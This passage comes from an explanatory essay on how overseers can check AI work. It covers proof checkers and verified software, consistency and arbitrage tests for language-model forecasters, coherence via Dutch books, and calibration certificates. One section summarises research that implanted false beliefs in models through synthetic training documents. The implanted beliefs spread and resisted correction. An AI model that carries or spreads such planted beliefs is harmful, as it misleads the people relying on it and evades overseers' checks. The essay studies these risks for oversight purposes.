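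The checker is also a program that might contain errors. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, mentions a bug in Lean that affected its *soundness*, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs, and recommends several tests before trusting AI-written Lean code. For the Riemann hypothesis, checkers written by different people in different programming languages all accepted the proof. The checkers' agreement, like that of the witnesses who named John, is strong evidence to the extent that they are unlikely to share a fault.

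### Proofs about software

The same methods can show that a program meets its specification. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Like the random chess positions, these inputs can reveal a fault but cannot show that the program has none.

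Claude instead proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash or memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Another proof checker, Rocq, verified the proofs. Claude also found and patched bugs in some libraries.

The proofs describe a mathematical model of a computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the model's main assumptions: a program that does one thing at a time, a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a particular description of how Linux behaves. Whether a real machine fits the model is contingent, so engineers have to examine and test it to find out. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, which run different compiled code. The guarantee also covers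 only the properties in the specification, so a compression library that never crashes could still return the wrong file every time.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fault that lay outside a proof. The program was a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had verified in Lean. Fuzz testing revealed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run, and the proof about zlib had taken for granted that this code worked.

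## Consistency checks on language-model forecasters

A proof checker can't determine who will win an election or whether a bank will fail, because more than one outcome is logically possible. Forecasters have to rely on what they know about the world, and in late 2026 the best AI forecasters predict such events roughly as well as the best humans.

The evidence comes from several competitions whose results only roughly agree. ForecastBench, on which the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity in July 2026, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about published figures such as share prices, and a program generates them from templates. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events, so they are probably a better test of judgment. On these, a system from Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

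Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim that AI has matched human forecasters compares AI systems that keep improving to human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats.

Live tournaments avoid the problem because humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In the Metaculus tournament where Wilson found almost no gap between the professional team and the best bots, individual professionals still took the top four places. In another contest, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports these standings. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with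 the best human forecasters.

AI systems still seem weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted think the systems still trail the top superforecasters on them.

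### Four checks in 2023

Language models were much worse forecasters in 2023, when Fluri and colleagues first tried consistency checks on them. They assembled 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants in all, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used four checks:

- **Negation:** the probability that over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and the probability that half or less will be must add up to 100%.
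- **Paraphrase:** different wordings of one question must get the same probability.
- **Monotonicity:** forecasts for five years between 2025 and 2040 must not fall if the quantity can only rise, or rise if it can only fall.
- **Bayes' rule:** P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both sides equal P(A and B).

The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The table shows each model's rate of strong violations.

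| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. But the rows are hard to compare because each check defines its score differently. A negation pair counts as a strong violation if its sum differs from 100% by more than 20 points. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 4 points is enough to count as one. The monotonicity score depends on the order of the five answers, and swapping two neighbouring years gives a score of only 0.05.

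Random variation explains some of the violations, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers repeated questions in exactly the same words and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Asking GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together reduced strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only five questions out of 104, so it may be chance, but there was no sign that improving consistency on one check improved it on the others.

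A violation proves that the answers cannot all be right, but some may be excellent. Kato gives an example that can be adapted to the weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked whether it will rain tomorrow, a forecaster says 0% or 100% and is always right. When asked whether tomorrow will be dry, the same forecaster always says 50%. Every pair of answers fails the negation check, although those about rain are perfect and those about dry weather are calibrated. An overseer who sees only "100% rain, 50% dry" can't tell which number to trust.

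Fluri and colleagues note that their checks also do not cover forecasts that influence what they predict. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, the bank may survive. Either forecast could prove accurate once people hear it, so the overseer must allow for two right answers.

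### The arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 tests, increased the number of checks to ten and measured them all in a common unit. The earlier negation score is the same for a forecaster who gives a claim and its negation 50% and 60% as for one who gives them 89% and 1%, because both totals are ten points away from 100%. But someone who gives the negation 1% should give the claim 99%, and an answer of 89% implies an 11% chance that the claim is false, which is eleven times as high.

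The *arbitrage metric* measures inconsistency as the largest profit, in dollars, that a bettor can guarantee against the forecaster however the claims turn out. The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices in a betting market, and the bettor may move each one to a new value. The bettor earns ln(new) − ln(old) dollars on a claim that turns out to be true, and ln(1 − new) − ln(1 − old) on one that turns out to be false. The bettor therefore gains by moving a probability towards the truth and loses by moving it away.

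For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this is −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3), or about one cent. The bettor earns it by moving the claim to about 45% and its negation to about 55%. If the claim is true, the bettor loses about 11 cents on it and gains about 12 on the negation. If the claim is false, the bettor gains about 10 cents on it and loses about 9 on the negation.

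Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of one cent or more as a failure. The answers 89% and 1% would guarantee the bettor nearly six cents. They also used a *frequentist metric*, which compares each mismatch with the random error of a forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens. They set its failure threshold at about the same level.

Each check must hold for every feasible set of outcomes. A bettor's guaranteed profit is the smallest profit they would make under any of these sets. The set that actually occurs is one of them, but the calculation doesn't distinguish it from the others.

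Language models wrote and screened many of the related questions, and a slip in wording can make a supposed logical constraint false. One question in the paper is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its detailed rules count a landing on or before 31 December 2030. If SpaceX first lands people there in mid-2030, the answer is yes under the rules but no under the title. A check that treated the two as paraphrases would penalise a forecaster who had correctly given them different probabilities.

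### Two imaginary forecasters

Two hypothetical forecasters at the start of summer 2024 illustrate what the ten checks can and cannot detect. Claim A is "England wins the men's European football championship", B is "Colombia wins the Copa América", and C is "China wins more gold medals than the United States at the Paris Olympics". All three claims turned out to be false, since England and Colombia lost their finals and China and the United States won 40 gold medals each.

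The *fifty-fifty forecaster* answers 50% to every question. The *certain forecaster* has no doubt that A, B and C will all come true, and gives 100% to everything true in that world and 0% to everything else. The table applies the ten checks to both, using the paper's short names. D is any claim that A implies, such as "England reaches the final".

| Check | Condition | Fifty-fifty forecaster | Certain forecaster |
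|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 = 1 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(D) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 1 ≤ 1 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 = 1 + 1 |
| And | P(A and B) is at least 0 and P(A) + P(B) − 1, and at most P(A) and P(B) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most 1 and P(A) + P(B) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1 |
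| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | Fails: 0.5 against 1 | 1 = 1 + 0 |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails: 0.25 against 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | Fails: 0.125 against 0.5 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | 1 = 1 + 0 |

The fifty-fifty forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the other three seriously, giving a trader who bets against it a guaranteed profit of about 17 cents on But, 7 cents on Cond and 19 cents on CondCond. The certain forecaster passes all ten.

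The more consistent forecaster is the less accurate one. On A, B and C, the certain forecaster has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, while the fifty-fifty forecaster has a score of 0.25. An overseer who chose by consistency would have chosen the wrong forecaster, though the same choice would have been right if the two finals and the medal race had gone the other way.

Adding more checks could expose further faults in the fifty-fifty forecaster, but none in the certain one, because its answers describe a possible world. Paleka and colleagues suggest letting an adversary choose checks on which a forecaster is likely to do badly. This would help against a forecaster that had learned to pass a fixed list, but the adversary could not find a check that the certain forecaster would fail.

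Real forecasters are seldom so sure of themselves, but they can make milder mistakes that are just as coherent. According to Alexander, top forecasters said in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven famous mathematical problems, was proved with AI that November. A forecaster who gave 5% to AI solving one of the problems that year and 95% to the negation would have passed the check both before and after the proof. One surprise does not show that 5% was unreasonable, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander describes the forecast as one of a run that underestimated AI progress.

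### Consistency and accuracy in 2024

The certain forecaster shows that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In practice, more consistent forecasters might still tend to be more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes. They used 242 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 based on news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

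The forecasters were language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with and without written reasoning. Most answered 5,000 groups of related questions. Their answers were often inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation pairs from the platforms. But in August 2026, de Neufville wrote that forecasting agents understood that probabilities add up to 100%.

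The researchers then calculated the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means the less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage, platforms | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, platforms | Frequentist, news |
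|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
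| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The combined correlations range from 0.49 to 0.85. Cond has the highest single correlation, 0.92, and its correlation is also high on the news questions. Several other checks have correlations near or below zero, and the correlation for negation is 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

Later papers tend to report this result without mentioning the variation. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), for example, summarises it as showing that consistency predicts forecast accuracy. That is fair for the combined scores, but someone who used only negation pairs on the news questions would have reached a different conclusion.

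The number of forecasters was also small. The plots of the combined scores show 14 for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions. By a standard calculation, the correlation of 0.85 has a 95% range of 0.58 to 0.95, and the correlation of 0.49 has a range of −0.12 to 0.83. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes independent forecasters, and several were the same model with and without written reasoning.

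### Why the consistent forecasters scored better

One likely explanation is that a more generally capable model understands the questions better and makes fewer slips, which would improve both its consistency and its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the correlation. For comparison, they correlated models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with their Brier scores. The correlations were 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

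All four combined consistency scores predicted the Brier scores better than the exam did, which is some evidence that consistency contains information about forecasting that a general exam lacks. But 0.49 and 0.38 are practically indistinguishable with 12 forecasters, and the researchers could match forecasters to exam results only approximately. A single exam is also a rough measure of capability, so a better measure might have predicted the Brier scores as well as consistency did.

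Random error is another explanation. Suppose a forecaster has coherent beliefs but adds an independent random error, with mean zero and variance v, to each answer. These errors raise the expected Brier score by v. They also make P(A) + P(not A) differ from 1, with an expected squared difference of 2v. If several forecasters have the same beliefs and differ only in the size of these errors, the less consistent ones will also be less accurate.

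This effect could be large. On the negation pairs from the platforms, the average guaranteed profit against o1-mini was 7 cents. For probabilities near 50%, random errors large enough to produce that profit would add about 0.035 to the Brier score, while the forecasters' scores on the platform questions ranged only from about 0.17 to about 0.23.

Consistency checks detect this noise but not errors in coherent beliefs, so the correlation could disappear if forecasters differ mainly in their beliefs. Something similar may have happened in an earlier study that Paleka and colleagues cite, because a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it however the question is worded. In that 2023 study, Raj and co-authors found little or no correlation between models' consistency under paraphrase and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

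Hedging may also contribute to the high correlations for some checks. A forecaster that stays close to 50% when it knows little will have a Brier score near 0.25, and like the fifty-fifty forecaster it will fail the But, Cond and CondCond checks, which have high correlations in most columns of the table. Hedging cannot explain all the correlations, because answering 50% passes the And check, which has correlations between 0.54 and 0.72.

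Under all these explanations, consistency can be useful for comparing forecasters like those in the study. They also imply that it could stop being useful if someone made a model more consistent without making it more capable or better informed. Paleka and colleagues found signs of this when they adjusted a model's answers to satisfy particular checks and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Improving consistency by training for accuracy seems easier than the reverse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions generated from news reports, with the reported outcomes as answers. They rewarded accuracy and good probabilities but not consistency. The outcomes gave the model information about the actual world, and it became more accurate. Its long-range forecasts also became more consistent.

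An overseer who relies on the correlations also depends on outcomes through the choice of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, because including a model that was both inaccurate and inconsistent would have unfairly strengthened their result. The same rule would exclude the certain forecaster, whose score is 1. But applying the rule requires known outcomes, so an overseer of forecasts about 2040 could not use it to remove a confident, coherent and badly mistaken forecaster.

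The choice of the Brier score matters too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin flip and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the rest, for an average score of 0.125. Another knows only the rare events' 5% frequency but does fairly well on the rest, and scores about 0.1. The second forecaster has the better score because lower is better, although someone worried about pandemics or wars might prefer the first. An overseer could therefore learn little about how well a forecaster predicts rare disasters from a consistency score that tracks average Brier scores.

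### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues suggest that the correlation may extend to more capable forecasters and longer horizons, so they released a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. The questions in a typical group in the paper are whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen.

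Researchers can score a forecaster on the benchmark immediately, and Chandak and colleagues used it to measure the consistency of their model's long-range forecasts. But if the 900 questions are logically independent, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ consistent ways to answer them. A forecaster who was certain of any one of these sets of answers would pass all 3,000 checks.

An overseer who treats a good consistency score as a sign of accuracy has to assume that the correlation between consistency and accuracy from summer 2024 still holds. This assumption is a substantive constraint, and the evidence for it comes from 1,242 resolved questions and a few models that are now out of date. Forecasting models have since improved a great deal, perhaps unevenly. Cond, the check with the highest correlation in 2024, compares conditional forecasts with ordinary ones. If a current system matches superforecasters on ordinary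 questions but not on conditional ones, as the experts in Alexander's account believe, it could fail Cond often even though its ordinary forecasts were excellent. Once the benchmark's questions resolve, researchers can recalculate the correlation for forecasts made years in advance.

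## Testing every probability constraint at once

A forecaster can pass checks on many small groups of questions while its answers as a whole are incoherent. Suppose three countries are each deciding whether to sign a treaty. A forecaster gives each country a 50% chance of signing, and gives each pair a 90% chance of deciding differently. The answers about any one pair are coherent. But with three countries and only two possible decisions, at least two countries must decide the same way. At most two of the three pairs can disagree, so the three probabilities of disagreement can add up to at most 200%. The forecaster's add up to 270%, and an overseer will notice the incoherence only by checking all three pairs together.

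The overseer can test every constraint at once by checking whether any single probability distribution over the possible worlds would produce the whole list of answers. The answers are coherent if such a distribution exists, so this test covers the ten separate checks on language-model forecasters and every other constraint that the laws of probability place on the same questions.

### De Finetti's theorem

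In 1937, de Finetti showed that the probabilities stated for a finite list of claims are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kemeny and Lehman, working independently in 1955, with proofs of one direction, that nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent probabilities.

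If the stated probabilities come from weights on possible worlds, any bet priced at those probabilities has an average profit of zero under the same weights. The same is true of any combination of such bets, so no combination can make money in every world.

The other half is easiest to see in the triangle of Mars forecasts, whose corners are the three kinds of possible world. A forecast of 50% for a landing by 2035 and 20% for a landing by 2040 lies outside the triangle, so we can draw a straight line that separates the forecast from the triangle. The direction from the forecast towards the line shows which way to bet on each claim, for the 2040 claim and against the 2035 claim. The bettor buys a 2040 ticket for 20 cents and sells a 2035 ticket for 50 cents. Whenever the bettor has to pay out on the 2035 ticket, the 2040 ticket pays too, so they keep at least 30 cents in every world. With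 more questions, a flat surface replaces the line and the argument is the same.

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate AI systems. Because these theorems are "if and only if" statements, the paper notes, a model whose answers pass cannot be shown to violate the probability laws by any further test of the same answers. The overseer has no constraints left to add, and every possible world is still a corner of the coherent set. Andrews therefore warns that the distribution behind a model's coherent answers could be arbitrary.

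Andrews makes the same point about choices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat states exactly when someone's purchases at different prices fit some consistent set of preferences. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on a scale where 1 means no detected inconsistency. A perfect score would show that some consistent set of preferences explains the purchases, but those preferences could be terrible.

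### The largest guaranteed profit

A *linear program*, a standard method of finding the best choice under linear conditions, can find the most profitable Dutch book. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each claim, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them, and the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most one dollar. If the forecaster gives claim i the probability pᵢ, the bettor's profit in a world w is

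Σ bᵢ × (wᵢ − pᵢ),

where wᵢ is 1 if the claim is true in w and 0 if it is false. The program works out this profit in every possible world and looks for the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. The result is zero if the answers are coherent and positive if they are not. (The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues uses a different kind of market, so its profits are on another scale.)

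In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

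The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The purchases cost 26.11 cents and the sale brings in 27.22 cents. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on that range and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside both, nobody pays anything. The bettor therefore makes about 1.11 cents in every world.

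This profit also measures how far the answers are from the coherent set. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would give 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. At least one probability must change by this much, because the three changes together have to close a gap of 0.0334.

The two quantities are always equal. If an opponent first announces a mixture of possible worlds and the bettor then chooses the stakes, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole dollar on the claim whose stated probability is furthest from the mixture's. The average profit equals that gap. The opponent therefore picks the mixture whose largest gap is smallest, and that gap is the distance to the coherent set. A real bettor has to choose the stakes first and profit in every world, but the minimax theorem of game theory shows that the order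 does not change the profit the bettor can guarantee.

The distance does not show which of the three numbers is wrong. The smallest repair by this measure changes all three equally, but this follows from the arithmetic and gives no information about the stock.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar used this method to test 15 language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 stock-days. Each stock-day was a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025. For each one, a model received the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be formed from these ranges, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked each question in a separate session with no access to the other answers. Including the variations described below, they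 collected 365,100 forecasts.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 19.9 cents, about a hundred times as much. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, as in the 2024 study by Paleka and colleagues. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

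The narrow range of Brier scores makes this correlation less impressive than it looks. If the returns followed a bell curve centred on zero with the given standard deviation, a forecaster who knew only that would expect to score about 0.205 on these 14 questions. Nobody can do much better, because tomorrow's return on a share is so hard to predict. The models therefore differed mainly in how far they strayed from sensible frequencies, and incoherence is one way of straying. The correlation may not hold among forecasters who differ in how much they know about an election or a war. Some of the models also finished training after the dates in question, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. A model that had memorised those outcomes would be both accurate and coherent.

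GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation between answers explains little of its incoherence. Its errors depended on the question, and averaging repeated answers helped only modestly.

Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced more incoherence. Part of this increase is automatic, because a bettor can ignore any added questions, so adding them never reduces the guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared lists of eight questions each. In one kind of list, the questions about combined events added up exactly to one of the simpler events, as the two narrow ranges add up to the wide one. In the other kind, they were spread over different events and were more loosely related. The tightly linked lists gave a bettor about 0.1 cents more per dollar for two stocks and 0.2 cents more for two days, which are small amounts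 but large relative to this model's average.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. Two of the most harmful were a remark that the person's gut feeling was around 70% and an expression of optimism about the stock. A note like the gut-feeling remark could reduce coherence by pulling the answers to both a question and its opposite towards 70%.

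Relevant facts about the world did not reliably help the model either. Naming the company made it less coherent, and adding a recent headline about the company made it much less coherent still. Asking all 14 questions in a single message reduced the incoherence almost to the level that rounding would produce, so a model can become much more coherent without receiving any new facts about the stock.

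Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found an average guaranteed profit of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar.

The paper illustrates the method's limit with a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent whatever events it is asked about, so it would score a guaranteed profit of zero and rank ahead of all 15 models.

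### When there are too many worlds

The linear program must account for every possible world. This is easy for one day's return, which has four possible worlds, and manageable for four days, which have 256. In general, each new claim can double the number of worlds. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

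An overseer with a long list must therefore settle for a partial test. Dragonevskiy, who proposes training models against a betting opponent, considers bettors who may combine only a few related questions at a time. A bettor limited to two of the treaty questions at once finds no guaranteed profit, but one who can combine three sells the forecaster a ticket on each disagreement and makes 23 cents per dollar staked. Raising the limit exposes more mistakes. Removing it entirely, which is the ideal case, gives the full test of coherence, and the forecaster of the 150% rise would pass that test.

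Dragonevskiy also reports a model close to that forecaster. In experiments, the seven-billion-parameter model showed almost no measured incoherence and was almost totally confident on most questions. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent coherence came from overconfidence.

### What answers alone can prove about calibration

Incoherent answers can still be calibrated, like those of the forecaster who always knows whether it will rain but gives dry weather a 50% chance every day. Kato works out how much calibration error one can prove from the answers and their logical relations without knowing the outcomes.

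Kato's main example adds two more kinds of day to this forecaster's record. Each kind makes up a quarter of all days.

| Kind of day | Chance of rain | Chance of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 100% | 50% | 150% |
| Third | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Fourth | 100% | 25% | 125% |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, with the two questions weighted equally. Its minimum size depends on which days we group to calculate the frequencies.

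If we group all days together, the average forecast is 50% for rain and 50% for dry weather. Both averages are right if it rains on half of all days, so the answers don't prove any error and the lower bound on error is 0.

Calibration in the usual sense groups the days on which the forecaster gave the same answer to the same question. The 50% forecasts of dry weather could be right if it rains on every day of the second kind and none of the first. But on days of the third kind, the forecasts add up to only 75%, so the errors in the two answers total at least 25 points however often it rains. The errors on days of the fourth kind also total at least 25 points. Grouping these days with others cannot cancel the errors in the rain forecasts, because it cannot rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days. These two kinds make up half of all days, and averaging over the two questions halves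 the error again, so the bound is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16.

The strictest version groups only days with the same pair of answers. The errors then total at least 50 points on each of the first two kinds of day and at least 25 points on each of the other two. The average total is therefore at least 37.5 points, or 3/16 per question. This minimum equals the average distance from the coherent set when we average over the questions instead of taking the largest gap. An auditor who reported that distance as ordinary calibration error would claim three times as much error as can be proved from the answers.

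Each of the three figures is the largest that anyone could prove from the answers. The ordinary calibration error is 1/16 if it rains exactly on the days given 100%, but 11/16 if it rains exactly on the days given 0%. The answers are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is actual.

For a coherent forecaster, all of these bounds are zero, because events could happen with exactly the stated frequencies without breaking any logical relation among the questions. Kato therefore interprets a *certificate* (a proven lower bound on the error) of zero as "not refuted".

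A positive certificate is also limited because it applies to the questions as a group and does not show which answers contain the error. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) had two systems, Jev and Laya, classify requests into narrow categories both directly and by combining their probabilities for broad categories with those for the narrow categories inside each. The two methods often gave incompatible probabilities. On one set of 1,000 requests, going through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Joy needed the correct categories to determine which method was more accurate for each system.

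Kato tested the method on Jev and three other systems, which sorted news stories and encyclopaedia entries by topic. For each item, a system had to choose among all the topics and separately give the probability that each topic applied and the probability that it did not. A betting program chose its stakes before seeing the answers for each item, then recorded the profit it would make in whichever possible world was worst for its bets. If the program makes money on average over many items, the answers cannot all be calibrated.

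Kato planned eight tests, one for each system on each collection, but Jev did not qualify for the full test on the encyclopaedia entries. The other seven tests all gave positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194, and needed between 170 and 1,580 items. The chance of a false result anywhere among the seven was at most 5%. When Kato used the correct topics to estimate the calibration errors, the certificates were about half to nine tenths of the estimates. The method had therefore found a good part of the error in these systems, but only because they were incoherent. Kato also points out that if the correct topics changed while the answers stayed the same, the certificates would not change.

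### A forecaster with a false assumption

A forecaster can be coherent and wrong without believing anything as odd as a 150% rise. Suppose two forecasters are estimating the chance that each of 20 bridge repairs will finish this year. They agree that each repair has a 50% chance if the government has approved emergency funding and a 20% chance if it has not. They also agree that the repairs are independent given the funding decision. The government has rejected the funding. The first forecaster knows this and gives each repair a 20% chance. The second is certain that the government approved the funding and gives each repair a 50% chance.

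The second forecaster has in effect taken a coherent distribution, removed every world in which the government rejected the funding, and scaled up the remaining weights to total 1. The result is still a distribution over possible worlds, so the forecaster's answers will be consistent whether the overseer asks about one bridge, all 20 bridges, the budget or the steel industry, and the linear program will always return a profit of zero. The forecaster can also say correctly that each repair would have a 20% chance if the government had rejected the funding. But it will say with 100% confidence that the government approved the funding, and the overseer can recognise this as a mistake only by finding out what the government did.

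Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced something similar in language models. In *Believe It or Not*, they trained models on tens of thousands of invented documents, all based on a detailed description of a world where a false claim was true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The models applied such claims well beyond the original subject. Tests for the cake claim included writing software for an oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. When a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the trained models usually kept to the false claim and often argued back.

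The method worked less well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Questioning can expose such a belief because the model still holds others that contradict it. Slocum and colleagues did not measure whether the models' probabilities were coherent, but their results suggest that a plausible falsehood can spread through a model's answers and leave few contradictions for an overseer to find.

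Resolved questions can expose the false assumption about the bridges. Suppose that 4 of the 20 repairs finish on time. Each one that does is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely on the second forecaster's probabilities as on the first's. Each one that does not is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely on the first's. Together, the outcomes favour the first forecaster by a factor of

1.6¹⁶ / 2.5⁴ ≈ 47.

The first forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25. If 10 repairs had finished on time, the outcomes would have favoured the second forecaster by about 87 to 1, even though neither forecaster's answers would have changed.

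Even when 20% is the right probability, there is about a 9% chance that seven or more of the 20 repairs will finish on time, which would wrongly favour the second forecaster. An overseer who started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster would also need more evidence. After the 47-to-1 result, the overseer would still give that forecaster a 68% probability of being right. A second set of 20 repairs with the same result would lower this to about 4%. Updating on outcomes would never correct the second forecaster itself, because it gives zero probability to the worlds in which the government rejected the funding, and updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

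The resolved questions must also depend on the false assumption. If the two forecasters agree about football, no number of football results will help the overseer choose between them. Independence matters too, as it did for the five witnesses. If the bridges came in five groups of four, and the repairs in each group always succeeded or failed together, then 4 successes out of 20 would amount to one success out of five, which would favour the first forecaster by only about 2.6 to 1.

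## Repairing and training forecasters to be consistent

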